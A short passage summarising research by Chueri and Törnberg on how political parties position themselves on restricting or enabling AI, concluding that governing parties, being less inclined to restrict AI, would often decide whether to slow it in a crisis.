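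Radical-left parties most clearly support restricting AI. Radical-right parties mostly describe AI as an opportunity, as conservatives and liberals do, even though research links exposure to automation with support for the radical right. Governing parties favor enabling AI more than opposition parties do, even after Chueri and Törnberg account for ideology and country. If slowing AI required a new vote during a crisis, the decision would therefore often depend on governing parties, which are less inclined to restrict it.
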